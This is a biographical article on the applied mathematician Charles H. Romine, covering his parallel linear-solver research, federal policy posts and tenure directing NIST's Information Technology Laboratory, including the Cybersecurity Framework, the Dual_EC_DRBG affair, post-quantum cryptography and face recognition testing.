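# Charles H. Romine: from applied mathematics to directing NIST's Information Technology Laboratory

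## Mathematics, supercomputing research and federal science policy, 1979–2011

Charles "Chuck" H. Romine is an American applied mathematician who worked for nearly four decades in the US government's research system and rose to the senior management of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce, makes measurements, runs tests and publishes specifications. It is not a regulator, and most of its specifications are voluntary standards, which organisations need not adopt unless a law or contract requires it. Its Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) covers computing, mathematics and statistics. According to NIST, ITL had more than 500 staff and guest researchers when Romine became its director in November 2011, and its work included cybersecurity guidelines for federal agencies and industry.

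These are his posts, as dated in the National Academy of Public Administration's *Charles Romine*:

| Years | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–1998 | Research staff, computer science | Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| 1998–2001 | Group leader, computer science | Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| 2001–2004 | Program manager, applied mathematics | Department of Energy |
| 2004–2009 | Senior policy analyst, information technology | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) |
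| 2009–2010 | Associate director for program implementation, ITL | NIST |
| 2010–2011 | Senior assistant to the director | NIST |
| 2011–2023 | Director, ITL | NIST |
| 2023–2025 | Associate Director for Laboratory Programs | NIST |

### Virginia and the thesis

Romine earned both his degrees at the University of Virginia. UVA Magazine's *Charles Romine* (2016) lists him in the College class of 1979, where he studied mathematics, and the Engineering class of 1986, the year he received his doctorate in applied mathematics. His adviser was James McDonough Ortega, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Charles Holland Romine*. Most of what Romine published in the following years was on the subject of his thesis, *Factorization methods for the parallel solution of linear systems*.

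A linear system is a set of n equations in n unknowns, which mathematicians write as Ax = b, where A holds the coefficients, x the unknowns and b the right-hand sides. For example, Gaussian elimination solves the system 2x₁ + x₂ = 4 and 6x₁ + 5x₂ = 16 by subtracting three times the first equation from the second, which leaves 2x₂ = 4. So x₂ = 2, and the first equation then gives x₁ = 1.

LU factorization is the same procedure with a record of the multipliers. The multiplier 3 goes into a lower triangular matrix L (all zeros above the diagonal), the reduced coefficients go into an upper triangular matrix U (all zeros below it), and A equals L times U. Here L has rows (1, 0) and (3, 1), and U has rows (2, 1) and (0, 2). Two triangular solves then give the solution. Forward substitution solves Ly = b from the top row down, which gives y = (4, 4). Back substitution solves Ux = y from the bottom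 row up, which gives x = (1, 2) again. The same L and U can be reused for any number of new right-hand sides.

Factorization takes far more arithmetic than a triangular solve. Heath and Solomonik, in *Parallel Numerical Algorithms*, write elimination as three nested loops around a single statement, which replaces the entry aᵢⱼ by aᵢⱼ − (aᵢₖ/aₖₖ)aₖⱼ. At step k that statement changes about (n − k)² entries, with one multiplication and one subtraction each, so the whole factorization takes about 2n³/3 operations. A triangular solve takes about n²/2 multiplications and as many additions, according to Heath's own course notes, also titled *Parallel Numerical Algorithms*. For n = 1,000, factorization takes about 667 million operations and one triangular solve takes about 1 million.

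The two triangular solves are only the last 0.3 per cent of the work, but speeding them up matters once the factorization runs in parallel. If 32 processors share the factorization perfectly, it takes only as long as 21 million operations on one processor, and the solves, if left on a single processor, then account for nearly a tenth of the total time. When L and U are reused for many right-hand sides, the solves take up almost all of the time.

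The triangular solve is hard to divide among processors because each unknown depends on all the ones before it: xᵢ = (bᵢ − ℓᵢ₁x₁ − … − ℓᵢ,ᵢ₋₁xᵢ₋₁)/ℓᵢᵢ. With 1,000 unknowns, each of the 1,000 steps has on average 500 multiply-and-add pairs, about 16 for each of 32 processors, and then the processors have to pass another number between them. Factorization also takes 1,000 steps, but each averages about 333,000 pairs, or some 10,000 per processor. Messages therefore add little to the time for factorization, but in the triangular solve they can easily take longer than the arithmetic.

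Romine's thesis covered both stages. The three loops of elimination can be nested in six orders, called the ijk forms after their index letters. All six do the same arithmetic but access memory in different patterns. Jack Dongarra, Fred Gustavson and Alan Karp had compared them for vector computers, which apply one instruction to a whole sequence of numbers. Romine analysed them for parallel machines, both for Gaussian elimination and for Cholesky factorization, a related method for symmetric positive definite matrices that requires less computation. He proved that when rows are assigned to the processors in turn, no other form can beat a version of kij on certain kinds of parallel machine. For columns assigned the same way, he could only conjecture a similar result for the kji form.

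The thesis's more original result concerned substitution. David Kuck's column sweep was already a good parallel method for a matrix stored by rows, but nobody had an efficient one for a matrix stored by columns. Romine showed that reordering the two loops of the substitution provides one, with some restrictions on the machine. In this ordering, each processor adds up the terms that involve its own columns, and the network combines the partial sums into the next unknown.

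### Oak Ridge, 1986–2001

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Department of Energy laboratory in Tennessee, were working on column storage when Romine joined in 1986. That year two mathematicians there, Al Geist and Michael Heath, published timings from an Intel iPSC hypercube. The machine had 32 processors, each with its own private memory, and messages had to cross at most five links. Their paper is the best guide to what Romine then worked on, although he was not an author.

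Geist and Heath found in *Matrix Factorization on a Hypercube Multiprocessor* that factorization parallelised well. For a Cholesky factorization with n = 512, assigning the columns to processors one at a time in rotation took 79.4 seconds. Giving each processor a block of 16 adjacent columns took 174.7 seconds, because the processors with the early blocks ran out of work. Passing messages around a ring and overlapping successive steps reduced the best time to 74.4 seconds. On large enough matrices, their programs reached 80 to 90 per cent of the theoretical maximum.

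Substitution worked well when the matrix was stored by rows but poorly when it was stored by columns. The parallel method for column storage had to send matrix entries between processors. It was slower than a method that used one processor at a time for every matrix that fit on the machine, the largest of which had more than 1,800 unknowns.

Storing the matrix by rows makes pivoting less efficient. Elimination divides by the diagonal entry aₖₖ, so it breaks down if that entry is zero and magnifies rounding errors if it is very small. Programmers usually avoid this by pivoting, which means searching the column for its largest entry and swapping that entry's row into place. One processor can do the search alone if the matrix is stored by columns, but all of them have to take part if it is stored by rows. In 1986 a programmer therefore had to choose between efficient pivoting and efficient substitution.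 Geist and Heath settled for row storage and named triangular solution with column storage among the problems that needed more work.

Romine addressed both sides of the dilemma in his 1988 papers. *LU factorization algorithms on distributed-memory multiprocessor architectures*, written with Geist, compared four algorithms, each combining a storage scheme (by rows or by columns) with a type of pivoting (swapping rows or swapping columns), for load balance, pivoting overhead and scope for pipelining. Pipelining, which starts one elimination step before the previous one has finished, can hide the time spent on the pivot search. Only column storage with row swaps and row storage with column swaps allow it. These two combinations were the most efficient, unless the programmer also unrolled the loops, a coding technique that applies several steps at once.

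That result made column storage attractive for factorization, provided somebody could fix the substitution step. Romine and Ortega published a short paper on triangular systems in *Parallel Computing*, and a 31-page paper by Heath and Romine in the *SIAM Journal on Scientific and Statistical Computing* compared row and column methods experimentally on a hypercube. *Modified cyclic algorithms for solving triangular systems on distributed-memory multiprocessors* (1988), which Romine wrote with Eisenstat, Heath and a fourth author, appeared in the same issue of the SIAM journal and added new variants and further test results.

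Heath's notes, which cite all three papers, group the methods into families. Fan-out and fan-in methods work on one unknown at a time. Fan-out broadcasts each new unknown to all processors, while fan-in combines the processors' partial sums to produce it. A wavefront method divides the running totals into segments and passes each segment on as soon as it is ready, so several processors can work on different unknowns at once. Short segments keep more processors busy but need more messages.

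A cyclic method circulates a single segment of p − 1 partly finished totals among p processors. The processor that holds column j takes the first total, computes xⱼ from it, updates the rest of the segment and sends it to the next processor. The first processor then does its remaining updates while the segment is away, and this overlap is the only source of parallelism. But the method moves the least data possible for a column-oriented algorithm.

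Heath's formulas for running time allow them to be compared. For illustration, suppose that n = 1,000, that there are 32 processors, that starting a message takes as long as 100 multiply-and-add pairs, and that transferring its data takes no time.

| Method | Time, in multiply-and-add pairs | Speed against one processor |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 500,000 | 1 |
| Fan-out on a hypercube, no overlap between steps | 516,000 | 0.97 |
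| Fan-out, steps fully overlapped | 116,000 | 4.3 |
| Wavefront, segments of 26 | 129,000 | 3.9 |
| Cyclic | 131,000 | 3.8 |

Without overlap, 32 processors are slightly slower than one. The better methods gain roughly a factor of four, a real improvement but a small one for 32 processors. The fully overlapped figure is a best case because, according to Heath, a hypercube allows much less overlap than a ring. The cyclic method does not depend on overlap, but it scales badly. To keep the processors equally busy after doubling their number, a user must increase the work at least sixteenfold, compared with fourfold for the wavefront method.

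Romine also did a good deal of service work for the field. *A Bibliography on Parallel and Vector Numerical Algorithms* (Ortega, Voigt and Romine, 1988), a report for NASA, catalogued the literature, and its online version grew to about 2,000 references. According to the authors' note, Ortega and Robert Voigt started the bibliography and supplied most of the entries, while Romine added a small percentage, put the file into a standard format, and maintained and distributed it from Oak Ridge. Heath's publication list at the University of Illinois includes two more pieces written with Romine, a 1989 guide to advanced computer architectures for the US Army Research Office and a 1991 report that modelled the speedup of sparse matrix factorization.

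In the 1990s Romine turned to iterative methods, which start from a guess and improve it instead of factorizing the matrix. The conjugate gradient method is the standard one for symmetric positive definite systems. Each iteration needs two inner products, which are sums of the products of matching entries in two vectors. Each processor can compute its own share of a sum, but all of them must then combine their results and wait for the total. In the textbook version the second inner product depends on the first, so the processors must wait twice per iteration.

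Romine worked with Eduardo D'Azevedo at Oak Ridge on cutting this cost, and the publication list *Charles H. Romine* includes a 1993 conference paper on variants of the method "with less synchronization overhead". The algebra behind one such variant is short. Let r be the residual, which measures how far the current guess is from satisfying the equations, and let p = r + βp′ be the new search direction, where p′ is the previous one. The method chooses β so that p·Ap′ = 0, and from this it follows that

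p·Ap = r·Ar − β²(p′·Ap′).

The last term is already available from the previous iteration, so the processors can compute r·r and r·Ar together, pool both sums in one exchange, and stop once instead of twice. The answers are identical in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors may build up differently on a real computer, so anyone who proposes such a rearrangement also has to check that it is stable.

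D'Azevedo and Romine then tried to spare programmers from writing messages at all. *DOLIB* (1994) described a library of routines that made the separate memories of the processors in an Intel iPSC/860 or Paragon supercomputer behave like one shared memory. A program declares a large array, which the library spreads over all the processors. The program then calls "gather" to fetch entries from whichever processors hold them and "scatter" to write them back.

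Unlike earlier systems of this kind, DOLIB needed neither support from the operating system nor elaborate protocols to keep every processor's local copies of the data up to date. It kept local copies only of data that no processor was changing, and left the programmer to clear those copies after an update. This was enough for problems such as tracking particles through a flow, where the flow field stays fixed during each time step. An input/output library that the two built on top of DOLIB made disk access on the Paragon more than ten times faster. According to a 1996 conference paper, shared-memory emulation had made it possible to simulate the motion of a billion atoms.

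He also co-wrote *Templates for the Solution of Linear Systems* (1994), a practical guide to iterative methods. His page on the MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical publications, lists a few more publications from the later 1990s, including a paper on applying several iterative methods to one system at the same time. By then he was moving into management, and in 1998 he became leader of the computer science group.

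### Energy Department and White House, 2001–2009

In 2001 Romine left the laboratory to become program manager for applied mathematics in the Office of Advanced Scientific Computing Research at the Department of Energy, which funded the laboratory. He already knew the department's applied mathematical sciences program as a recipient of its funding, since it had supported DOLIB and, before that, Geist and Heath's hypercube experiments. A program manager solicits proposals, sends them to outside scientists for review and recommends which ones to support. No particular grant or initiative from these years appears in NIST's biographies of Romine, so his influence on the department's mathematics is hard to judge.

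The length of Romine's time at the Energy Department is slightly uncertain. NIST's biography lists 15 years at Oak Ridge, four at the Energy Department and five at the White House. Counted from 1986, those years run to 2010, but the biography gives 2009 as the year he joined NIST. The National Academy of Public Administration's dates, which put him at the Energy Department from 2001 to 2004, leave no gaps or overlaps. NIST most likely counted calendar years or rounded up.

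From 2004 to 2009 he was senior policy analyst for information technology at OSTP, the White House office that advises the president on science. His job was to advise the president's science adviser on all technical and policy matters involving information technology. His influence was indirect, because the agencies hold the research money. Interagency groups published federal research plans in his field, for cybersecurity in April 2006 and for advanced networking in September 2008. Committees of agency staff wrote plans of this kind. His official biographies do not connect him with either plan, and the documents that demonstrably carry his name are scientific.

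Romine held only one leadership post during these years, in 2007. NITRD's *Charles H Romine* lists him as acting director of the National Coordination Office from January to October. NITRD, the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program, grew out of the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991. Each member agency keeps its own computing research budget, but the agencies report their spending in a common format and meet in working groups to compare plans and avoid duplication. The coordination office supports those groups and works with the agencies and the White House budget office on a legally required annual supplement to the President's Budget, which describes the work of the whole programme.

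Romine headed the coordination office between two permanent directors, Simon Szykman and Christopher Greer. The director of OSTP appoints the head of the office, and Romine held his OSTP post continuously until 2009, so the role looks like a temporary assignment for someone who already knew the agencies.

### First posts at NIST, 2009–2011

Romine joined NIST in 2009 as associate director for program implementation in ITL, the laboratory he would later direct. In 2010 he moved to the office of NIST's director, Patrick Gallagher, as senior policy adviser (the National Academy of Public Administration lists his title as senior assistant).

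In October 2010, NIST created the post of Associate Director for Laboratory Programs (ADLP) as part of a reorganisation. NIST's *The New Steel Conference Speaker* (2011) describes the reorganisation as the first major realignment of the agency's programmes in 20 years. The ADLP oversees all of NIST's laboratories and is principal deputy to the director. By February 2011, Romine was acting ADLP.

NIST's six laboratories at the time were those for physical measurement, materials, engineering and information technology, and the centres for nanoscale science and neutron research. This was a wider remit than his own research, which had stayed within numerical computing, but he had by then spent a decade funding, advising on and coordinating other people's work. He was still acting ADLP when he took over ITL on 21 November 2011.

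## Cybersecurity and the growth of the laboratory, 2011–2023

Romine took over ITL from Cita Furlani, who had run it for six years and had worked at NIST for 30. According to Federal News Network, Furlani said that knowing he would succeed her made leaving "a little bit easier", and she planned to stay on for two or three months to help.

An organisation chart from NIST (2012) lists six divisions: applied mathematics, networks, computer security, information access, software and statistics. Donna Dodson headed computer security, and Jim St. Pierre was Romine's deputy.

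About a month into the job, Romine said in a radio interview that the "ubiquity of computing devices" was driving his plans for the laboratory. The Benton Institute's *New head of NIST's IT lab says cloud, mobile to drive vision* reports that he also wanted to work on cloud interoperability, which lets customers combine or switch between providers of rented computing. A year later, Federal News Radio reporter Jason Miller interviewed him and named cybersecurity as the laboratory's biggest challenge.

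In FedTech's *On the Cutting Edge* (2013), Romine also listed cybersecurity first among ITL's major projects. He said that NIST had helped with cloud computing by clarifying the definition, so that people discussing it now meant the same thing. He hoped to do the same for "big data".

### Budget, staff and awards

The table below gives ITL's size. Its first row comes from Federal News Network's report on the succession, the second from an undated NITRD biography, and the third from the Commerce Department's biography of Romine in his next post.

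| Period | Annual budget | Employees | Guest researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, at the succession | $120 million | 367 | about 160 |
| Undated, while he was director | $120 million | nearly 400 | about 200 |
| After he left ITL in 2023 | $160 million | nearly 400 | about 200 |

The budget grew by a third, but US consumer prices rose by about 35 per cent between 2011 and 2023, so the laboratory's purchasing power stayed roughly the same. The number of employees grew by less than a tenth, and guest researchers made up more than half of the increase in people. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Names Kevin Stine Head of Information Technology Laboratory* puts the combined total at more than 600 under Romine's successor, compared with more than 500 in 2011.

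NIST's *2016 Arthur S. Flemming Award*, the citation for a prize given to federal employees, states that ITL's budget nearly doubled in Romine's first four years, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The biographies' figure may be old, or the citation may include money from other agencies, which pay ITL for work such as fingerprint research. But even $160 million is well short of double $120 million, so the claim needs better evidence.

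In the same citation, NIST credited Romine's efforts with establishing the Cybersecurity Framework, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (where companies and NIST staff build and test example security systems) and a quantum computing centre run with the University of Maryland. It also credited him with leading national programmes on online identity and cybersecurity education. NIST's *2019 Presidential Rank Award*, for senior career officials, honours him for turning ITL into the country's leading institution for research on measurement in information technology.

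Award citations are written to praise, and these two credit the director with his laboratory's work. Some of that work began before his appointment, including the online identity strategy, which the White House launched seven months earlier, in April 2011.

### The Cybersecurity Framework

The framework began with Executive Order 13636, which President Barack Obama signed on 12 February 2013. A bill on the security of critical infrastructure had failed in the Senate the year before. Private companies own most of this infrastructure, which includes power grids, banks and water supplies, and many opposed new regulation. Obama instead gave NIST a year to produce a voluntary framework, with a preliminary version due after eight months.

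NIST asked for written advice in February 2013, held five public workshops around the country between April and November, and published the preliminary version for comment in October. It released version 1.0 on the deadline, 12 February 2014. It probably helped that NIST is not a regulator, because companies could describe their weaknesses at a workshop without admitting them to an agency that might fine them.

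The original framework sorts the work of security into five functions. A water company, for example, might use them like this:

| Function | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Identify | Lists its pumps, computers and suppliers, and the risks to each |
| Protect | Limits who can log in, trains staff and keeps backups |
| Detect | Monitors its networks for signs of a break-in |
| Respond | Contains the attack and tells those affected |
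| Recover | Restores service and corrects what went wrong |

Version 1.0 divided the functions into 22 categories and 98 subcategories. Each subcategory is an outcome, such as having an inventory of physical devices, with references to existing standards that explain how to achieve it. A company lists the outcomes it achieves now (its current profile) and those it wants to achieve (its target profile). It bases its work plan on the difference between the two.

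Industry could accept the framework fairly easily because it mostly organised standards that companies already knew. However, each company sets its own target, so one that claims to use the framework may still have poor security. In May 2017, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to use the framework.

NIST issued version 2.0 of the framework in February 2024, after Romine had left ITL. It is meant for organisations of every kind and has a sixth function, Govern, which covers who in an organisation decides about risk and is accountable for it. According to NIST's *Minutes of the Wednesday, February 12, 2025 Virtual/Hybrid Meeting* (2025), Kevin Stine, by then director of ITL, told NIST's advisers a year later that an earlier version existed in 13 languages and that translators were working on version 2.0 in seven. The translations are good evidence of international interest, but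 they don't show whether the framework prevents break-ins, which is much harder to measure because companies need not report whether they use it.

Adam Sedgewick, a NIST policy adviser, led the drafting. Romine managed the laboratory that supported it, and in August 2013 he described the project to FedTech as a collaboration with the Department of Homeland Security and infrastructure owners. Apart from the award citation, little connects him personally with the framework's content. NIST later used a similar method to develop its AI Risk Management Framework.

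### The weakened random number generator

NIST's reputation for neutrality suffered serious damage between the third and fourth workshops. On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been weakening encryption standards. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, but it also advises NIST on cryptography. Suspicion fell on Dual_EC_DRBG, one of four random number generators in NIST's Special Publication 800-90A, a standard. NIST's *Cryptographic Standards Statement* (2013), issued five days later, denied that the agency would "deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard".

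Encryption depends on random numbers because programs use them to make secret keys. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. But an attacker who can predict the random number generator's output can compute the key directly, however strong the cipher is.

A generator of this type produces a long sequence from a short secret number s, called its state. Dual_EC_DRBG does so with two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added, and sP means the sum of s copies of P. Computing sP from s is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from sP. Leaving out some details, the generator outputs most of the digits of sQ and uses sP to set its next state.

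Now suppose that whoever chose the points secretly knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can multiply the output by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

This gives the generator's next state, from which the attacker can compute all its later output. The generator leaves out only 16 bits of each number, so the attacker must check about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do very quickly.

The NSA had supplied P and Q. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who later reviewed the affair for NIST, identified two warnings that NIST should have heeded. Researchers discovered the possible trapdoor in 2005, and others showed in 2006 that the output was biased, which alone should have disqualified the algorithm. Withholding more bits would have removed the bias, and it would also have closed the trapdoor by leaving an attacker too many possibilities to check. The NSA said the change was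 unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

NIST added instructions for users who wanted to generate their own points, but it recommended the NSA's points, and products had to include them to pass NIST's validation programme. More than 50 validated products contained the algorithm, although many did not use it by default.

*Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) recounts press reports that the NSA paid RSA Security $10 million to make the algorithm the default in a widely used toolkit, and that hackers linked to the Chinese government altered its parameters in Juniper Networks equipment in 2012. If the second report is right, a weakness designed for American surveillance also benefited the Chinese government.

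NIST first published the standard in 2006, three years before Romine arrived, but the version at issue in 2013 dated from January 2012, about two months after he became director of ITL. By then the warnings had been public for years. Nothing suggests that he took part in the decision to keep the algorithm, and a new director was unlikely to have examined every technical document in progress, but his laboratory could have removed it and did not.

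### The review and the reforms

NIST advised users to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG within days of the news reports and reopened the standard for comment. In April 2014 it dropped the algorithm from its draft revision, citing its own evaluation and the public's loss of confidence (NIST, 2014). The final revision followed on 24 June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*.

Patrick Gallagher, then NIST's director, also asked the agency's main outside advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to examine how NIST made cryptographic standards. The committee recruited seven experts, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, the cryptographers Ron Rivest and Bart Preneel, and Steve Lipner of Microsoft. The experts held two teleconferences and a full-day meeting at NIST, and each wrote a report. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014)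 contains these reports and the committee's conclusions.

Felten thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a trapdoor, and that NIST's staff had believed in good faith that there was none. Their mistake was to defer to the NSA. A member of NIST's staff told the panel that NIST had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether there could be one. This lesson is useful because NIST can answer the second question without judging the NSA's honesty. Cerf considered the staff "probably overly hard on themselves", but he agreed that NIST needed enough mathematicians of its own to avoid relying on the NSA's judgement.

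The committee recommended more technical staff, better records, more involvement from outside cryptographers, and open competitions where appropriate. It also said that NIST must be able to reject the NSA's advice.

NIST specialists Dodson and Andrew Regenscheid described how the agency made standards, and their colleague John Kelsey gave the panel a detailed history of the algorithm. The minutes list Romine at all three sessions but do not attribute any briefing to him. When the committee published its findings in July 2014, acting director Willie May spoke for NIST.

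Romine's role in the affair is clearest in the agency's response, which he was scheduled to present to the committee in Boulder, Colorado, on 7 October 2014 (NIST, *October 2014 VCAT Meeting Agenda*, 2014). In his slides, he promised that NIST would acknowledge every NSA contribution to its guidance (Romine, *NIST Cryptographic Standards Program*, 2014). He reported that NIST had published its agreement with the NSA and was reconsidering the terms. He also listed a new cryptographer, a guest researcher and a faculty appointment, a small start on the staffing problem.

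NIST directed an additional $6 million to cryptography and related security work, and announced an appeals procedure for people who believed the agency had not followed its own process (NIST 2015). It also proposed to withdraw six old standards. One was the Escrowed Encryption Standard of 1994, the basis of the "Clipper chip", which would have let the government hold copies of users' keys. According to Kostyuk and Landau, NIST had four cryptographers when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG and more than three times as many by 2019.

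NIST completed its new rules on 31 March 2016 in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (Regenscheid, 2016). The nine principles include transparency, openness and technical merit. Dodson said in a statement that the agency wanted standards fit for use worldwide, according to Nextgov's *NIST pledges 'global acceptability' in crypto standards* (2016). Anyone proposing a change to a draft now had to do so in writing. If the NSA helped design an algorithm, NIST would name the agency, though not necessarily the individuals.

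Tanja Lange, a cryptographer at Eindhoven University of Technology, criticized the first draft of the rules in *Comments on NISTIR 7977*. She objected that NIST praised the NSA's expertise where it should have explained how it would become independent. Daniel Bernstein, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, wrote on the cr.yp.to blog (2014) that NIST issued standards too quickly for proper scrutiny. He also did not trust NIST not to communicate privately with the NSA.

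Preneel, by contrast, later told Kostyuk and Landau that NIST was doing its best in a difficult situation, and Lipner regarded the affair as something that had happened to NIST, not something it had caused. Kostyuk and Landau call Bernstein largely an outlier. But his suspicion is hard to refute, because NIST cannot use written rules to prove that unwritten conversations have stopped, and the law still requires it to consult the NSA. The better protection is to have outsiders try to break an algorithm before it becomes a standard.

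### Encryption that resists quantum computers

NIST's next large cryptographic project gave outsiders that opportunity. Most public-key encryption, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open network, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or of a related problem on elliptic curves. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve both problems. No such computer existed when NIST started the project, but an adversary can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once one is built.

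Romine was discussing quantum-resistant cryptography before the Snowden reports. In his August 2013 interview with FedTech, he explained Shor's result and said that NIST was preparing to investigate resistant systems. He expected practical consequences in 10 or 20 years but thought the work had to begin immediately. He was right that it would take a long time, since the first standards took another 11 years.

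In March 2014, Regenscheid and the mathematician Dustin Moody were scheduled to explain NIST's preparations to a federal advisory board, according to a meeting agenda from NIST (2016). A workshop followed in 2015, and in December 2016 NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to submit algorithms.

| Date | Stage | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Deadline for submissions | 82 received, 69 accepted for the first round |
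| January 2019 | Second round | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round | 7 finalists and 8 alternates |
| July 2022 | First selections | 4 chosen, 4 more kept for study |
| August 2024 | First standards | 3 |

The submissions came from 25 countries, which Kostyuk and Landau take as a sign that cryptographers were again willing to work with NIST. NIST avoided calling the process a competition because its new rules for competitions required a single winner and it wanted several algorithms based on different mathematics.

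That caution proved sensible. In early 2022 Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, showed that a laptop could break Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend. A few weeks after the July selections, two researchers in Leuven broke SIKE, one of the four algorithms kept for study, in about an hour on a single processor core. Both candidates had survived years of examination, but these attacks ended their chances, unlike the warnings about Dual_EC_DRBG.

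NIST selected Kyber for agreeing on keys, and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Kyber's security depends on a problem close to Romine's old subject. Gaussian elimination easily solves 2x₁ + x₂ = 4 and 6x₁ + 5x₂ = 16, giving x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. If small errors change the right-hand sides to 5 and 15, elimination gives x₁ = 2.5 and x₂ = 0, which is badly wrong because subtracting three times the first equation also triples its error.

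Kyber hides its secret in equations with small deliberate errors of this kind. An attacker could guess two unknowns, but the middle-strength version has 768, and its arithmetic wraps around at 3,329, as a clock's does at 12. Elimination fails because the errors soon grow too large, and nobody knows a fast way to solve the equations, even with a quantum computer.

Moody led the project, within a cryptography group managed by Lily Chen. Romine directed the laboratory from the first workshop to the 2022 selections, and the staff increases he reported in 2014 helped the project. Daniel Smith-Tone, listed on Romine's slides as a new cryptographer, co-wrote NIST's 2016 report on the subject with six others. There is no sign that Romine judged the candidates himself.

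Some critics of the process remained unconvinced. In August 2022 Bernstein, who had worked on several of the submissions, announced a lawsuit against NIST to obtain records of its dealings with the NSA over the project.

NIST published the first three standards on 13 August 2024, after Romine had moved to overseeing all the agency's laboratories. The standards are based on Kyber, Dilithium and SPHINCS+. In March 2025 the agency chose HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup for Kyber.

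Adoption has been fastest where a few companies can change software for everyone. By late October 2025, most human web traffic through Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, used post-quantum key agreement. Signatures are slower to replace because the new ones are much larger and because browsers, certificate issuers and websites all have to change together. Banks, factories and government offices also have old equipment that is hard to update, so the old and new methods are both still in use in 2026. NIST's draft timetable of November 2024 gives federal agencies until 2035 to stop using the vulnerable methods.

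## Face recognition testing, AI standards and testimony to Congress, 2011–2023

In the Face Recognition Vendor Test, NIST tests algorithms submitted by companies and universities. The programme dates from 2000, so Romine inherited it. Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of ITL wrote its most influential report. Romine's part was mainly to explain the results to Congress.

### How NIST tests face recognition

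Any organisation in the world can enter NIST's face recognition tests free of charge. It sends NIST a program, and NIST runs it on photographs that the developer has not seen. NIST's scientists cannot look inside the program, and the program may not learn from the test images. NIST publishes the program's error rates under the developer's name. Many entries are prototypes, so a good score does not guarantee that the company sells the same software.

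A face recognition algorithm first finds the face in a photograph. A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers, and the algorithm compares two such lists to calculate a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold the operator has set, the system reports a match.

One-to-one verification compares two photographs, for example to unlock a phone or check a passport. One-to-many search compares one photograph with a database, as police do when they have a picture of an unknown suspect.

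Both can produce two kinds of error. A false match links photographs of two different people, and a missed match fails to link two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more missed ones. At a passport gate, a missed match is usually a nuisance, because the traveller can try again, while a false match may let in an impostor. In a search for a suspect, a false match can lead police to accuse an innocent person.

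The size of the database can also affect the number of false matches. Suppose an algorithm makes one false match in every 100,000 comparisons of different people. If it simply compares a new face with every entry, a search of 250 airline passengers produces 0.0025 false matches on average, but a search of 12 million mugshots produces 120. Some developers have designed search algorithms whose false match rate hardly depends on the size of the database.

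Police investigators often use no threshold. The system then returns a fixed number of faces, perhaps 50, even if the right person is not in the database, and a human examiner decides whether any of them matches.

Face recognition accuracy improved greatly while Romine ran the laboratory. In his written statement for the House Committee on Homeland Security's *About Face* (2020), he reported that 16 organisations took part in the 2013 test. In 2018 NIST tested 127 algorithms on 26 million mugshots of 12 million people, and the best algorithm failed in about 0.25 per cent of searches. Most of those failures involved injured faces or old photographs. Romine attributed the improvement to deep convolutional neural networks, which learn useful features of a face from large numbers of examples.

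### The 2019 study of demographic effects

High average accuracy can hide large differences between groups of people. Much of the public debate about this relied on two studies of software that guesses a person's gender rather than recognising who the person is. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) measured the differences in face recognition by running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people.

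The photographs came from four US government collections: mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The border photographs were of lower quality than the others. Only the mugshots had labels for race, so the team used country of birth for the rest and restricted that analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

These were the main results. The false match column is for one-to-one verification.

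| Comparison | False matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|
| Region of birth | Highest for West Africa, East Africa and East Asia; lowest for Eastern Europe | Higher for Africa and the Caribbean in border photographs |
| Race, in US mugshots | Highest for American Indians; also raised for Black and Asian people | Higher for Asian people and American Indians; lowest for Black people |
| Sex | Two to five times higher for women | Often higher for women, with many exceptions |
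| Age | Higher for children and the elderly | Often higher for younger people, with many exceptions |

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Missed match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

These factors are ratios, so their practical effect depends on the underlying rate. If one group's false match rate is 1 in 100,000 and another's is 100 times as high, 10,000 comparisons of different people yield on average 0.1 false matches in the first group and 10 in the second, which is still only 0.1 per cent. A passport gate compares two different people only when somebody presents another person's document, which is rare, whereas a search always compares a face with those of many other people.

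Most systems apply the same threshold to everyone. Grother and colleagues criticised academic studies for adjusting the threshold until each group had the same false match rate, which hides the difference in rates that users of a real system would experience.

The team did not investigate causes, but it found that several algorithms from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. Their developers had probably trained them on more East Asian faces, so more varied training data might reduce the differences elsewhere. Photographs or labels may also explain part of the pattern. Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, a trade group, pointed out that one accurate algorithm had a false match rate of about 1 per cent for people born in Somalia and 0.07 per cent for people born in neighbouring Ethiopia. Facial features alone seem unlikely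 to account for that gap.

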